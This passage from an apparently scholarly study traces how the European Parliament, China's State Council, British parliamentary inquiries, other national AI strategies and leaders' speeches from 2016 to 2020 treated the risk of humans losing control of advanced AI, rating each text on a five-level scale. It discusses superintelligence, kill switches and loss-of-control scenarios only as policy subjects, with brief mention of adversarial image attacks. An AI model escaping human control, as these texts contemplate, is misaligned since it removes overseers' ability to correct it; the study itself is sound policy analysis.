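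Five months later, the White House paired the same two fears, that humanity could lose control of its destiny and that it could go extinct. Unlike the White House, Delvaux wrote as if preparation could help, but her draft included little preparation for this danger. She proposed a register of advanced robots and a European agency that would report to the Parliament every year on developments in robotics and AI, but she didn't connect either proposal with the warning.

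Committee members tabled more than 380 amendments to the draft in October 2016, five of them to recital I. Parltrack, a website that republishes the Parliament's records, shows how far apart members were:

- Marietje Schaake of the Netherlands and Kaja Kallas of Estonia, both from the liberal group, wanted to delete the recital altogether.
- One member wanted AI to surpass people only "to some degree".
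- Another kept the warning but moved it to "some future point", and replaced preparation with close monitoring.
- Delvaux herself replaced "within the space of a few decades" with "in a long-term perspective".

Schaake and Kallas's reasons can only be guessed from their other amendments. Schaake also tried to delete the opening recital, on Frankenstein's monster and other imagined machines, and to replace talk of a new industrial revolution with a sentence about the falling cost of producing goods and services (Parltrack, *21 Amendments of Marietje SCHAAKE*). Kallas, who later became Estonia's prime minister, wanted to specify that European industry could benefit from common rules "once technologies emerge and mature" (Parltrack, *Activities of Kaja KALLAS*). Both seem to have wanted a sober document about the economy, where a sentence on the survival of the species would not have fitted.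 By contrast, at least one member proposed a new recital citing Stephen Hawking's objections to the development of AI, but the committee did not take it up.

The committee's version, in Delvaux (2017), *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, is dated 27 January 2017. In this version, the recital became recital Q and lost most of its text.

| Part of the recital | Draft, May 2016 | Committee, January 2017, and resolution, February 2017 |
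|---|---|---|
| When | "within the space of a few decades" | "in the long-term" |
| What may happen | AI could surpass human intellectual capacity | the same |
| Condition | "if not prepared for" | cut |
| First danger | to humanity's capacity "to control its own creation" | cut |
| Further dangers | to its control of its destiny and "the survival of the species" | cut |

Thirteen of the original 63 words survived: "whereas ultimately there is a possibility that" and "AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". Schaake and Kallas clearly wanted the warning removed. Delvaux's position is less clear, because Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX* runs deleted and added words together. She certainly gave up the date, but she may have kept the rest or offered to drop it. Either way, the members who voted for the report accepted the cut. The remaining prediction has no stated consequence,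 so a reader could take it as good news as easily as a warning. The recital about Frankenstein's monster stayed in, although Schaake and at least one other person wanted it deleted.

The committee also added a recital, directly after the shortened sentence, asking for "the possibility of human control and verification" in automated decisions, such as those made by a public authority. In paragraph 3, members declared it essential to guarantee that "humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". Delvaux had asked for research programmes with a short-term check on their results. In paragraph 7, the committee instead asked for research into "the possible long-term risks and opportunities" of AI and robotics, but it did not specify the risks. The committee thus added control to the requests in the text while removing the only explanation of why control might fail.

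### What the Parliament asked for

The full Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017. It kept the recital's wording, but the letter changed from Q to P because members dropped an earlier recital about lost jobs and a possible tax on robots. Members held recorded votes on several other recitals, but Parltrack lists none on this one. The whole text passed by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*.

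The European Parliament can't propose laws itself, but Article 225 of the EU's founding treaty lets it ask the European Commission for a proposal. If the Commission declines, it must give its reasons. In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the Parliament used this power to request a directive on civil liability for developments foreseeable over the next 10 to 15 years. That period would exclude most of what "in the long-term" might mean. The Parliament also expressed the view that human control should be guaranteed, but it didn't request a law on this.

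The annex does address controllability, in a voluntary code for robotics engineers and a model licence for designers. The code calls reversibility "a necessary condition of controllability" and says a robot should carry a model of which of its actions it can undo, so that users can return to an earlier and better state. This suits a robot that has put a box on the wrong shelf, but helps less with one that has sold shares or given somebody the wrong medicine, where the best protection is to stop the action before it happens. To make stopping possible, designers "should integrate obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", provided these are "consistent with reasonable design objectives", which presumably lets a designer leave out the switch if it would spoil the product. The licence also recommends "trustworthy system design principles", two years before the EU expert group published its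 guidelines on trustworthy AI.

The Commission saw less need for new law. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*, it replied that EU legislation already applied to robots, including the directives on machinery and general product safety. Those laws deal with ordinary product dangers, such as an industrial arm hitting a worker.

In May 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, trade unions and other groups and advises the EU's institutions, also took up the principle of control. It adopted an opinion on AI by Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member, that called for a "human-in-command" approach, in which machines remain machines and people keep control over them at all times. The committee agreed with the Parliament on this almost word for word, but took a firmer position on responsibility. The Parliament had asked the Commission to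 consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", liable for the damage they cause. The committee rejected legal personality for robots, arguing that makers who could pass liability to their machines would have less reason to make them safe. It also listed superintelligence, a subject the Parliament had trimmed in February, among eleven areas of concern. The opinion was not binding, but Muller later joined the EU expert group, where she could argue for its approach again.

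### Two readings of "controllable" in China's plan

China's State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. It is much longer than the Japanese and European texts and deals mainly with industry, research and national power. It aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The word "controllable" (*kekong*) occurs in three important places in the translation by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), *Full Translation*.

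The first is in a paragraph on the challenges of AI. The State Council expected effects on jobs, law, privacy and international relations, and told officials to minimise risk and "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". The Foundation for Law and International Affairs' *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2023), a separate translation, uses the same three adjectives, and Xi Jinping repeated them in 2018. The second is in a passage on research and industry, where the State Council wanted China to lead in theory and technology and to make sure that "applications are secure and controllable". The third is in a paragraph on supervising AI, which said that development should stay within "the sphere of secure and controllable".

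The translators introduced the change from "safe" to "secure" in the English versions. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both, so the State Council did not make this distinction.

On one reading, "controllable" describes how AI behaves and how it affects society. The text around the first and third passages supports this reading. Around the third, the State Council asked for risk assessment, systematic testing methods, safety certification and supervision of algorithms from design to use. It wanted evaluators to examine a system's complexity, uncertainty and interpretability, which determine whether a person can predict and correct it. Elsewhere it planned tools for testing the security of algorithms, and solutions for emergencies in complex AI scenarios.

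On the other reading, the word means national control over a technology, as it often did in Chinese policy on computing. Legislators had applied the phrase "secure and controllable" to core information technology and critical infrastructure in the National Security Law of 2015, and many foreign companies suspected that it meant "Chinese-made". Several passages in the plan fit this reading. The State Council complained that China lacked major original results in core algorithms, high-end chips, basic software and key equipment. It described AI as a contest in which China had to take the strategic initiative, and called for an indigenous platform for self-driving vehicles. Even the paragraph on supervision begins with national security and the protection of secrets.

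The first reading fits the three passages better. The State Council did not use the word "controllable" when it discussed dependence on foreign chips. The second passage is the most doubtful, because it mentions the commanding heights, but it applies the word to "applications". If officials had been thinking of foreign suppliers, they would more naturally have applied it to technology, which comes just before it in the same sentence. None of the three passages uses the usual formula for self-reliance, *zizhu kekong*, roughly "indigenous and controllable". The plan was also fairly open to the outside world, encouraging foreign AI companies to set up research centres in China and Chinese ones to buy firms abroad.

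The two meanings can coexist, since an official who distrusted a foreign chip might well think that nobody could control the behaviour of a system built on it. The first reading also covers two kinds of control. In two of the three passages, the state is to control the *development* of AI, which is different from an engineer being able to shut down a system. Either kind of control can exist without the other. For example, a government might have firm authority over every AI company in the country and still face a system that none of those companies can correct.

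The State Council came nearest to that problem in a clause on international cooperation, under which China would strengthen the study of shared problems "such as robot alienation and safety supervision". The translators do not explain "robot alienation". In Marxist philosophy, alienation (*yihua*) can mean that something people have made gains power over them, which would be close to Delvaux's fear about humanity's "own creation". It may also mean something milder, such as robots coming between people or going wrong. In the paragraph on supervision, officials were to concentrate on employment in the near term and on "social ethics" in the long term, and nothing there suggests concern about machines escaping control.

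The plan's ambitious research goals included forms of combined human and machine intelligence whose learning would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", and systems that act and decide autonomously. The State Council proposed to build very capable AI, as NITRD had a year earlier, but unlike NITRD it did not list goal misspecification or name research topics such as value learning.

### Levels and obligations

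| Text | Level | Who was to act | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's G7 proposal, April 2016 | 2 | G7 governments | invitation to a discussion |
| Delvaux's draft, May 2016 | 3 | the Commission | none; a committee draft |
| European Parliament's resolution, February 2017 | 2 | the Commission, robot designers | request to the Commission; voluntary code |
| Japan's draft guidelines, July 2017 | 2 | developers | voluntary |
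| China's plan, July 2017 | 2 | ministries, local governments | instructions from the cabinet |

The Japanese guidelines show a weakness of the five-level scale. They include practical measures for keeping control, such as shutdown, but are at level 2 because Kozuka's account of them mentions no scenario in which people lose control. Delvaux's draft ranks higher because of a one-sentence warning that proposed no measures. The resolution asks for research on long-term risks, which is part of what level 4 requires. It would probably have reached that level if the committee had kept the warning and directed the research at the risk it described.

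China's rating depends on what "robot alienation" means in the plan. If it means that machines turn against the people who made them, the State Council named a form of loss of control and promised to study it, which would meet the wording of level 4. Level 2 is the more cautious rating, because the State Council did not define the term and mostly used "controllable" to describe the direction of a whole industry.

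The order changes when the three are compared by what they required. The European Commission had to respond to the Parliament, and did. Japanese developers had no obligations. China's State Council could give orders, and China Justice Observer's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), a legal database entry, lists the plan as government policy in force nationwide. The Ministry of Science and Technology was to set up an office to carry it out. By 2025 the country was to have "AI security assessment and control capabilities", along with a first set of laws and ethical norms. The plan also called for companies to regulate themselves and for tougher penalties for abusing data, violating privacy or acting against public morals.

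These safety instructions were much less precise than the economic ones. The State Council wanted China's core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and a trillion by 2030. It set no comparable figure for safety, such as a share of research spending or a number of systems to test, so officials had no numerical target for measuring progress towards "controllable" AI.

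## What the other national strategies said about safety, 2017 to 2020

A committee of British MPs published the results of an inquiry into AI on 12 October 2016, the same day the White House released its two documents on the subject. By June 2018 Britain had added an industry review, a spending package, a House of Lords inquiry and a government reply to the Lords. Most countries published little more than a finished strategy, but the British papers also include what experts told Parliament and how ministers answered. A reader can therefore trace a concern from witness to minister and see at what stage it was dropped.

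### British MPs, an industry review and a spending package

The MPs received written evidence from groups that worried about loss of control. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), the transcript of a hearing on 24 May, lists a joint submission from Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute, the Global Priorities Project and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research group in Cambridge.

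By October the committee was publicly emphasizing more ordinary systems. Tania Mathias, the interim chair, said that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots of *Star Wars*, and that existing machines had "narrow and specific roles", according to WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016). Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn* also quotes her as saying it was too soon for rules covering the whole sector but careful scrutiny should begin at once.

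In *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wanted the government to consider issues including accidental bias, transparent decisions, and methods to verify that AI is "operating as intended", according to Digital Watch's *UK parliamentary committee calls for proactive measures to tackle challenges*. That last aim could be read broadly to cover value alignment, since a system with the wrong goal is not operating as intended. The MPs also proposed a standing commission on AI to examine the technology's implications and set principles. The government replied in January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. That November, ministers announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the nearest equivalent to the proposed commission.

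In between, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, chief executive of BenevolentTech, carried out a government review of AI. The UK Government (2017) presented their proposals as a way to "stay ahead of the competition". They made 18 recommendations and predicted that AI could add £630 billion to the British economy by 2035, according to Research Live's *Government review outlines plan for UK to become AI ‘world leader’*. The recommendations were about skills, data, research capacity and getting more organisations to use AI. When Hall and Pesenti mentioned safety in their plan for "data trusts", they meant that organisations should share data in a "fair, safe and equitable way". Their job was to help the industry grow, so there was little reason to expect them to discuss superintelligence.

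The AI Sector Deal, an agreement between government and industry, carried out many of their ideas in April 2018. It was worth up to £950 million, of which £603 million was new money and £342 million came from existing budgets. A further £250 million went to connected and self-driving vehicles. The new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation got £9 million, and a fund to help regulators deal with new technologies got £10 million. The Future of Life Institute had suggested to the White House that 5% of AI funding go to safety research. The same share of the Sector Deal would have been about £47 million, roughly five times the budget of the Centre, whose task was to advise the government, not to do technical research. Ministers had promised in their industrial strategy to "lead the world in safe and ethical use of data and artificial intelligence". This was meant to give citizens and businesses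 confidence, partly so that they would use AI.

### What witnesses told the Lords about superintelligence

The House of Lords, Parliament's unelected second chamber, set up the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017 to study the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. The committee received 223 written submissions and questioned 57 witnesses. Its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), was not binding, but the government had to respond to it.

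The peers defined general AI in their opening chapter, then said they would use "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow systems unless they stated otherwise. They wrote that narrow systems had made great progress and would probably affect people most, while general AI had seen "little to no progress". They cited one written submission for this, from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge.

The committee returned to the subject in a chapter on public attitudes. Many AI researchers and others connected with AI development told it that Hollywood and careless journalists had given the public too dark a view of AI. Witnesses said that such stories drew attention to "threats which are still remote", such as superintelligent AI, and away from more immediate problems. The committee cited submissions on this point from the AI researcher Toby Walsh and from John Naughton, a professor who writes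 about technology. Witnesses who wanted a more positive account also feared that the public would turn against AI as it had against genetically modified crops in the 1990s. Developers therefore had a commercial reason to play down alarming scenarios, though this doesn't mean they were wrong to call the threats remote.

In September 2017, however, eight of the committee's members had visited DeepMind in London and met two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The company's aims included building "the world's first general purpose learning machine that can adapt to any task". The members also heard that AI was in its infancy and that nobody could fully comprehend what future systems would be able to do. DeepMind worried that early regulation might hinder research. Even someone who agreed with Wooldridge that general AI had hardly advanced might want to know what DeepMind would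 do if it succeeded, but the note of the visit, published in an appendix, does not list that among the topics.

Two months later some of the peers went to Cambridge. Sarah Dillon, who studied stories about AI at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told them she was less concerned about malevolent machines than about systems that were incompetent, or whose values did not match society's closely enough. This is close to value alignment, although Dillon meant cultural values, which are often unclear and which a machine may copy from the past. Three researchers from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk spoke about an arms race between countries and about "bad actors", meaning hackers and other malicious people who might use AI to tailor attacks to far more victims. The Future of Humanity Institute had sent written evidence, which the committee cited on fraudulent emails.

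So the people best placed to explain loss of control to the committee appear in its conclusions mainly as experts on cybercrime. They may have chosen the topic because policymakers could act on it, or because several of them were about to publish a long study of malicious uses of AI. The committee wrote in its summary that it had discussed machines far more intelligent than people, but believed the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature".

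The Lords committee used history to support its caution, as the White House had. Its appendix on British policy since the 1970s recalls that the mathematician James Lighthill doubted in 1973 that general-purpose AI would arrive within the century, and calls his assessments "arguably prescient". Unlike the White House, the committee did not use its chapters on risk and regulation to ask officials to watch for milestones towards general AI, so it had no plan for finding out if it was wrong.

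### Control, robustness and misuse in the Lords inquiry

In the committee's April 2018 report, "control" often refers to control of data. The committee chose the term "data control" over "data ownership" because its meaning was clearer to lawyers. The report discusses human control over machines mainly in relation to autonomous weapons. Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor at the University of Sheffield, described several degrees of such control. With a "fire-and-forget" missile, a person chooses the target and the missile adjusts its course to reach it. The American Patriot system makes a decision and gives a person a brief period to veto it. A fully autonomous weapon finds its own targets.

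The British Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". A drone that selects and attacks people by following a programmed pattern does not understand intent, so the ministry could class it as merely "automated", and its assurance that Britain had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons would not apply. Other governments based their definitions on how much control people had. The Dutch definition covered a weapon that picks its own targets after a human decides to deploy it, in an attack that people cannot stop once it has begun. This describes a loss of control, though only of one weapon during one attack. The committee asked the British government to bring its definition into line with other countries' within eight months.

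Witnesses told the inquiry that someone could alter a picture or a road sign so slightly that people would notice nothing, but an image-recognition system would identify a different object. The committee remarked that most such attacks were not yet "robust", since they failed when the viewer zoomed in or changed the angle. It applied the word to the attacks, though robustness ordinarily means a system's ability to withstand them. NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, suggested considering compulsory outside checks on AI systems. The committee called only for more research on how to protect data from sabotage.

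The peers on the committee came a little closer to general worries about control when they considered who should pay for damage. They could foresee an AI system causing harm, particularly "when an algorithm learns and evolves of its own accord", which resembles the emergent behaviour that American officials had listed as a hazard in 2016. But they treated it as a question of compensation and wanted the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, to examine it.

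The committee was more demanding on misuse. Researchers in Cambridge had suggested leaving about 1% of AI research on high-risk applications unpublished, while other witnesses preferred guidelines to firm rules. The committee recommended that public funders refuse money to any AI researcher who had not explained how others might misuse the work and how to prevent it. The same condition, worded slightly differently, could have applied to research on systems that might escape control.

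The committee also proposed five principles for an "AI code". Under the fifth, nobody should ever give AI the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". This makes human control a principle, but only for powers that people give to AI. In his book, Bostrom fears a machine that acquires such powers without anyone deciding to grant them.

### What the government accepted

The UK's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), which the business secretary presented to Parliament that June, answers the committee's 74 recommendations one by one or in small groups. The committee had judged the real risks of AI to be more mundane than superintelligence and made no recommendation about it in the chapters on risk and regulation, so the government had none to accept or reject in its replies to those chapters.

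The government agreed that a general law on AI would be inappropriate and that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own fields. The funders accepted the advice on misuse but thought their existing ethical reviews would cover it. On weapons, the government replied that the Ministry of Defence had "no plans to change the definition".

The sharpest disagreement about safety was over whether AI systems must be able to explain their decisions. The committee had called it unacceptable to use any system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could explain its decisions fully, even if this delayed some uses of neural networks. The UK Government answered that too much emphasis on transparency might deter developers and, in medicine, deny patients useful care. The health department preferred partial methods, such as showing how much weight an algorithm gives to each piece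 of information. Both sides had a case, since an AI system that reads scans may find tumours that doctors miss even if nobody can explain how it works, but a doctor who can't see why it reached a result has little basis for overruling it.

The government did point to one working form of human oversight. As passed, the Data Protection Act 2018 required organisations to tell people when they had made a fully automated decision about them. The person then had one month to ask the organisation to reconsider or to make a new decision with human involvement. This could help someone whose benefit claim a computer had wrongly refused. It protects individuals from particular decisions, and works only if the organisation can still overrule its software.

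The Lords had also wanted a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree on a framework for ethical AI. The government replied by listing its new institutions and the Sector Deal's funding, but did not say whether it would hold a summit. Britain hosted a summit on AI safety in November 2023.

### Canada, France, Germany, India, Russia and Estonia

Alan Bernstein, president of CIFAR, the research charity in charge of Canada's strategy, told the Lords that the strategy aimed to attract AI talent home from the United States. The federal government provided C$125 million in 2017 for research centres in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. CIFAR's overview of March 2017 lists four goals: more researchers, the three centres, a national research community, and "thought leadership" on the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications of AI. Neither safety nor control is among them. Geoffrey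 Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, became chief scientific adviser to Toronto's new Vector Institute. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger of machines taking control.

In France, the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani wrote a set of proposals at the prime minister's request. When they appeared in March 2018, President Macron promised €1.5 billion and a network of research institutes. Villani concentrated on health, transport, the environment and defence. His discussion of safety was largely about auditing opaque algorithms and about weapons. France's official definition of a lethal autonomous weapon required a "total absence of human supervision", which excluded any weapon with a link to its commanders. Villani mentioned existential threats to humanity as long-term speculation, then turned to the algorithms already in daily use.

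The German strategy of November 2018 aimed to make "AI made in Germany" a mark of quality, with €3 billion by 2025, which a 2020 update raised to €5 billion. Wolfgang Wahlster, then head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, had told the Lords that the country was concentrating on manufacturing. The three ministries distinguished "strong" AI, which would equal or exceed human intellect, from "weak" AI, which solves particular problems. They based their policy on the weak kind, so loss of control to a very capable machine was outside its scope. The German word *Sicherheit*, like the Chinese *anquan*, means both safety and security, and the strategy covers both the reliability of systems and protection against attack.

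India's government think tank, NITI Aayog, hoped to use AI to meet social needs, particularly in health, agriculture, education, cities and transport. Its discussion paper of June 2018 proposed two kinds of research centre but could not commit the money for them. The paper's ethics chapter covers fairness, transparency, privacy and security. For accidents, NITI Aayog suggested judging developers by whether they had been negligent, and limiting their liability if they had taken proper care in designing, testing and monitoring a product. This approach is sensible for a faulty diagnostic program, but it assumes that a court can assess the harm afterwards.

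President Putin approved Russia's strategy by decree in October 2019, after the state-controlled bank Sberbank had led work on a draft. The strategy sought growth and technological independence, and a federal AI project with its own budget followed. Its safety principle prohibited the deliberate use of AI to harm people and required users to reduce the risk of other bad effects. The strategy also described "universal (strong)" AI that could solve varied tasks and adapt as a person does. It warned that achieving such AI might have negative as well as positive consequences, because of the social and technological changes it would bring. Most strategies said less about general AI, but Russia's did not address whether people might be unable to stop it.

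Under its AI strategy, Estonia, a country of 1.3 million people, planned to spend about €10 million between 2019 and 2021, largely on getting public services and companies to use AI. Officials called an AI application a *kratt*, after a creature in Estonian folklore that someone builds from hay and household tools to do their work. A kratt without enough to do turns on its master. Experts prepared the strategy, and they treated AI systems as tools that carry out human intentions, so that responsibility stays with the person or body using them. This legal premise leaves little room for the loss of control in the folk tale. The experts were thinking of liability for such things as self-driving vehicles, and they rejected a separate legal personality for machines.

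### Ratings

| Document | Level | Passage that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| House of Commons inquiry, 2016 | at least 1 | checks that AI operates as intended |
| Hall-Pesenti review, 2017 | at least 1 | safe sharing of data |
| AI Sector Deal, 2018 | at least 1 | support for "safe" uses of data and AI |
| House of Lords inquiry, 2018 | 3, narrowly | witnesses' view of superintelligence as a remote threat |
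| British government's reply, 2018 | 2 | right to ask for a human decision |
| Canada, 2017 | 0 | four goals, none on safety |
| France, Villani, 2018 | 3 | existential threats mentioned and set aside |
| Germany, 2018 | at least 1 | reliable and secure systems |
| India, 2018 | at least 1 | liability for faulty products |
| Russia, 2019 | at least 1 | principle of safety |
| Estonia, 2019 | at least 1 | liability for self-driving vehicles |

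"At least" marks a rating that one more sentence could raise. Canada's rating is based on CIFAR's overview, which is very short. The Lords inquiry is borderline because the peers only reported witnesses' view that superintelligence was a remote threat, and did not describe what it might do. A stricter reader would rate it level 2, based on the fifth principle of the AI code. None of these passages includes a measure to address loss of control, which level 4 requires.

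### Why the texts resemble one another

Ministries of industry had a large part in the work. Britain's business department issued the government's reply and shared the Office for AI with the department for digital affairs, culture, media and sport. Germany's economics ministry was one of three authors, and Estonia's was closely involved. Such ministries exist to help companies grow, which helps explain the attention to skills, data and investment. But the emphasis was much the same in Canada's strategy, which a research charity ran, in France's proposals, which a mathematician wrote, and in India's strategy, which a think tank wrote. Giving other departments more influence might not have changed much either. In Britain the health department argued against the Lords' strict rule on explanations, and the defence ministry kept the definition that the Lords wanted to replace.

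Governments and parliaments also borrowed from one another. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence took evidence from the governments of Japan, South Korea and China, and was "greatly impressed" by the clarity of the Canadian and German plans. It urged Britain's national AI institute to learn from both countries' research centres and recommended measuring British policy against foreign examples. It also listed five earlier British studies that it had tried to build on. A similar view of regulation recurred in Britain. In 2016 the MPs thought it too soon for specific rules on AI, in 2017 the Royal Society preferred to regulate sector by sector, in 2018 the Lords agreed, and two months later so did the government. Each may have been right, but if the later authors had read the earlier work, the four verdicts are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be. Direct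 copying of passages about safety is harder to show. The Lords mainly admired other countries' choice of a national speciality.

The idea of a race came up several times in evidence to the Lords. Joseph Reger, a technology chief at Fujitsu, said that AI needed no regulation because it was "a competitive race". Ocado, an online grocer, thought that lighter rules in China were speeding up experiments there. Nvidia pointed to a $5 billion investment by one Chinese city and to the $20–30 billion that Baidu and Google were spending on research. The committee, however, dismissed vague talk of Britain "leading" in AI as unrealistic, and passed on a warning from Cambridge that countries in an arms race might neglect safety. It wanted Britain, as a medium-sized country, to specialise in pioneering ethical AI, much as Germany specialised in factories. This would suit Britain's universities, law firms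 and financial companies. Matt Hancock, the minister responsible, similarly saw "gaps across the world that no one has yet filled".

All three causes help to explain why the strategies are mostly about growth. They explain less well why the strategies passed over loss of control, since even a business ministry in a hurry could have included a paragraph on it. The Lords gave a more direct reason, that general AI had made almost no progress and the real risks lay in more ordinary systems. The German ministries' choice to focus on weak AI fits the same belief.

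Tim Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee, spoke in a January 2026 debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence (House of Lords, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). He was still optimistic about AI's potential but "increasingly alarmed" about its direction, especially in defence. He said that superintelligence was now the explicit goal of major companies and that many experts expected it within five to ten years. He also regretted that governments had not followed his committee's advice to copy the Warnock inquiry of the 1980s, which had settled the ethics of fertility treatment before Parliament made law. International competition had not eased since 2018 and British ministers still wanted growth, but the date by which experts expected superintelligence had changed a great deal. One politician's change of emphasis proves little about dozens of governments, but it is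 what one would expect if the earlier forecast had been the main reason they set the subject aside.

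## What leaders said in speeches, 2016 to 2020

On 12 October 2016, the day the White House released its two documents on AI, *Wired* published an interview with President Obama about the technology. Over the next three years, the leaders of Russia, Britain, France and China also spoke about AI, as did UN Secretary-General António Guterres. Several of them mentioned control, and two mentioned machines turning on humanity. But they mostly worried about what people would do with AI, whether hackers, rival governments, armies or collectors of personal data.

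### Hackers and other malicious users

MIT News' *President Obama discusses artificial intelligence* reports that Obama, who was guest-editing *Wired*'s November issue, chose Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, to discuss AI with him at the White House. In a passage that MIRI reprints, Obama mentioned Elon Musk's concern about superintelligent machines. He said that, "as a precaution", there was some prudence in thinking about benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. He put general intelligence three or five decades away, "if ever".

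He was more worried about a simpler danger, an algorithm with the single job to "go penetrate the nuclear codes and figure out how to launch some missiles", as quoted in FedScoop's *White House unveils new goals for AI*. He told his national security team "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted them to worry about hostile groups breaking into systems, a problem he considered much like existing cybersecurity work.

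In that example, a narrow program poses a catastrophic risk. The National Science and Technology Council had connected extinction with superintelligent machines, so Obama went further than his own officials on this point. He did not discuss whether the hackers could stop a program that was teaching itself. If they couldn't, the attack would also be a loss of control, even though they had built the program to do harm.

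In *PM's speech at Davos 2018* (May, 2018), delivered at the World Economic Forum on 25 January, Theresa May, then Britain's prime minister, spoke mainly about trade, jobs and social media. She acknowledged public fears that people "with malevolent intentions" would exploit new technologies, and she wanted to stop algorithms from perpetuating their developers' biases. She came closest to the subject of control when she promised that the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would work with other countries on "the safe, ethical and innovative deployment of Artificial Intelligence". She was promoting Britain as a place to build AI companies, as did the Sector Deal three months later. She praised DeepMind as a British success but did not mention that it was trying to build general AI.

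The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge welcomed the announcement the same day. Its *Welcoming UK leadership* describes the new body's task as ensuring that AI is "developed safely and responsibly", whereas May had spoken of deployment. This may just be loose paraphrase, but the two differ, since rules on deployment would come too late for a system that escaped its developers' control during testing.

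May based her optimism on history, saying that electricity and factories had alarmed people at first but that societies had found ways to make them work for everyone. Similarly, she said Uber had "got things wrong along the way" on safety and workers' protections, but she wanted to correct those problems rather than shut the company down. This approach does not help with an AI system that people can no longer correct.

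### Rival states

On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin gave an "open lesson" in Russia's Yaroslavl region for the start of the school year, which the Kremlin expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online. In his opening remarks, printed in *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (Putin, 2017), he told the children they would have to outdo Russia's competitors, some of which had larger populations and better technology. He later said that AI brought "colossal opportunities, but also threats that are difficult to predict", and followed this with a sentence that became famous: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world."

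In *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, Meyer (2017) reported that Putin called an AI monopoly strongly undesirable and promised that Russia, if it led, would share its know-how as it shared nuclear technology. Meyer pointed out that Putin was not describing a plan for Russia to take over. Putin also predicted that countries would fight future wars with drones.

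Putin's famous sentence is about national power, and it holds only if AI obeys whoever builds it. Meyer compared Putin's remarks with the fears of Bostrom and Musk that one project might race ahead of all the others, and added that the AI itself might then hold the power. Russia's strategy of October 2019 was somewhat more specific about the threats, with a warning that universal AI might have negative consequences. It also kept the emphasis on national strength, and CSET's *Russia's AI Strategy* (2019) lists technological sovereignty among the strategy's principles.

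Emmanuel Macron presented France's AI strategy at the Collège de France in Paris during a day of debates linked to Villani's proposals. Cassard (2019), in *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle*, dates the event to 29 March 2018, while Campus France's *Strategy on artificial intelligence* gives 30 March. The Campus France page summarises the speech as a bet on "human intelligence and the attraction of the best researchers". In an interview with *Wired*, Macron also warned that AI could jeopardise democracy. He expected citizens to demand to know "what is behind this algorithm that plays a role in my life" (Axios, *Macron on how AI will shape the future, and threaten democracy*, 2018). He said this while explaining why France should invest heavily in a "winner takes all" race with the United States and China.

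Investment alone would not meet the citizens' demand, because algorithms made in France can be as opaque as those made in America. Villani's proposals for auditing algorithms addressed that demand more directly. Villani had also mentioned existential threats, though only as speculation, while Macron's warning about democracy was closer to ordinary politics.

Xi Jinping spoke to the Politburo, the top leadership of the Chinese Communist Party, on 31 October 2018. Gao Wen, a Peking University professor who sat on the committee advising on the 2017 plan, had first lectured the members on AI. The state news agency Xinhua published a summary of Xi's remarks, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives in English. Most of the summary concerns growth, public services and the "initiative in global science and technology competition". Near the end, Xi asked officials to analyse and prevent potential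 risks and to "ensure that AI is secure, reliable, and controllable".

This summary is evidence about the disputed meaning of "controllable" in China's plan. Xi used other words to call for independence from foreign suppliers, asking that core technologies be "firmly grasped in our own hands". He used "controllable" in the sentence about risk, which supports the reading that the word describes how AI behaves and affects society, though that sentence also mentions national security.

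Xi said less about safety than the State Council had in its 2017 plan. The plan included safety certification and the study of "robot alienation", while Xi listed "autonomous operation" among the new characteristics of AI without calling it a problem. His brevity probably means little. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI note that such high-level documents often give safety only a sentence or two, in a DigiChina *Forum* comparing the 2018 session with a later one.

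### Weapons that choose their own targets

Guterres came closest to treating control as a separate subject. On 5 November 2018 he told the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, that he had three concerns about new technology. The first two were lost jobs and the abuse of the internet. The third, centred on AI, was "the question of human agency, the problems of control". In *Machines with Power, Discretion to Take Human Life Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant* (Guterres), he accepted that machines did many things better than people, even medical diagnosis. He then said that weapons that could select and destroy targets by themselves "should be banned by international law".

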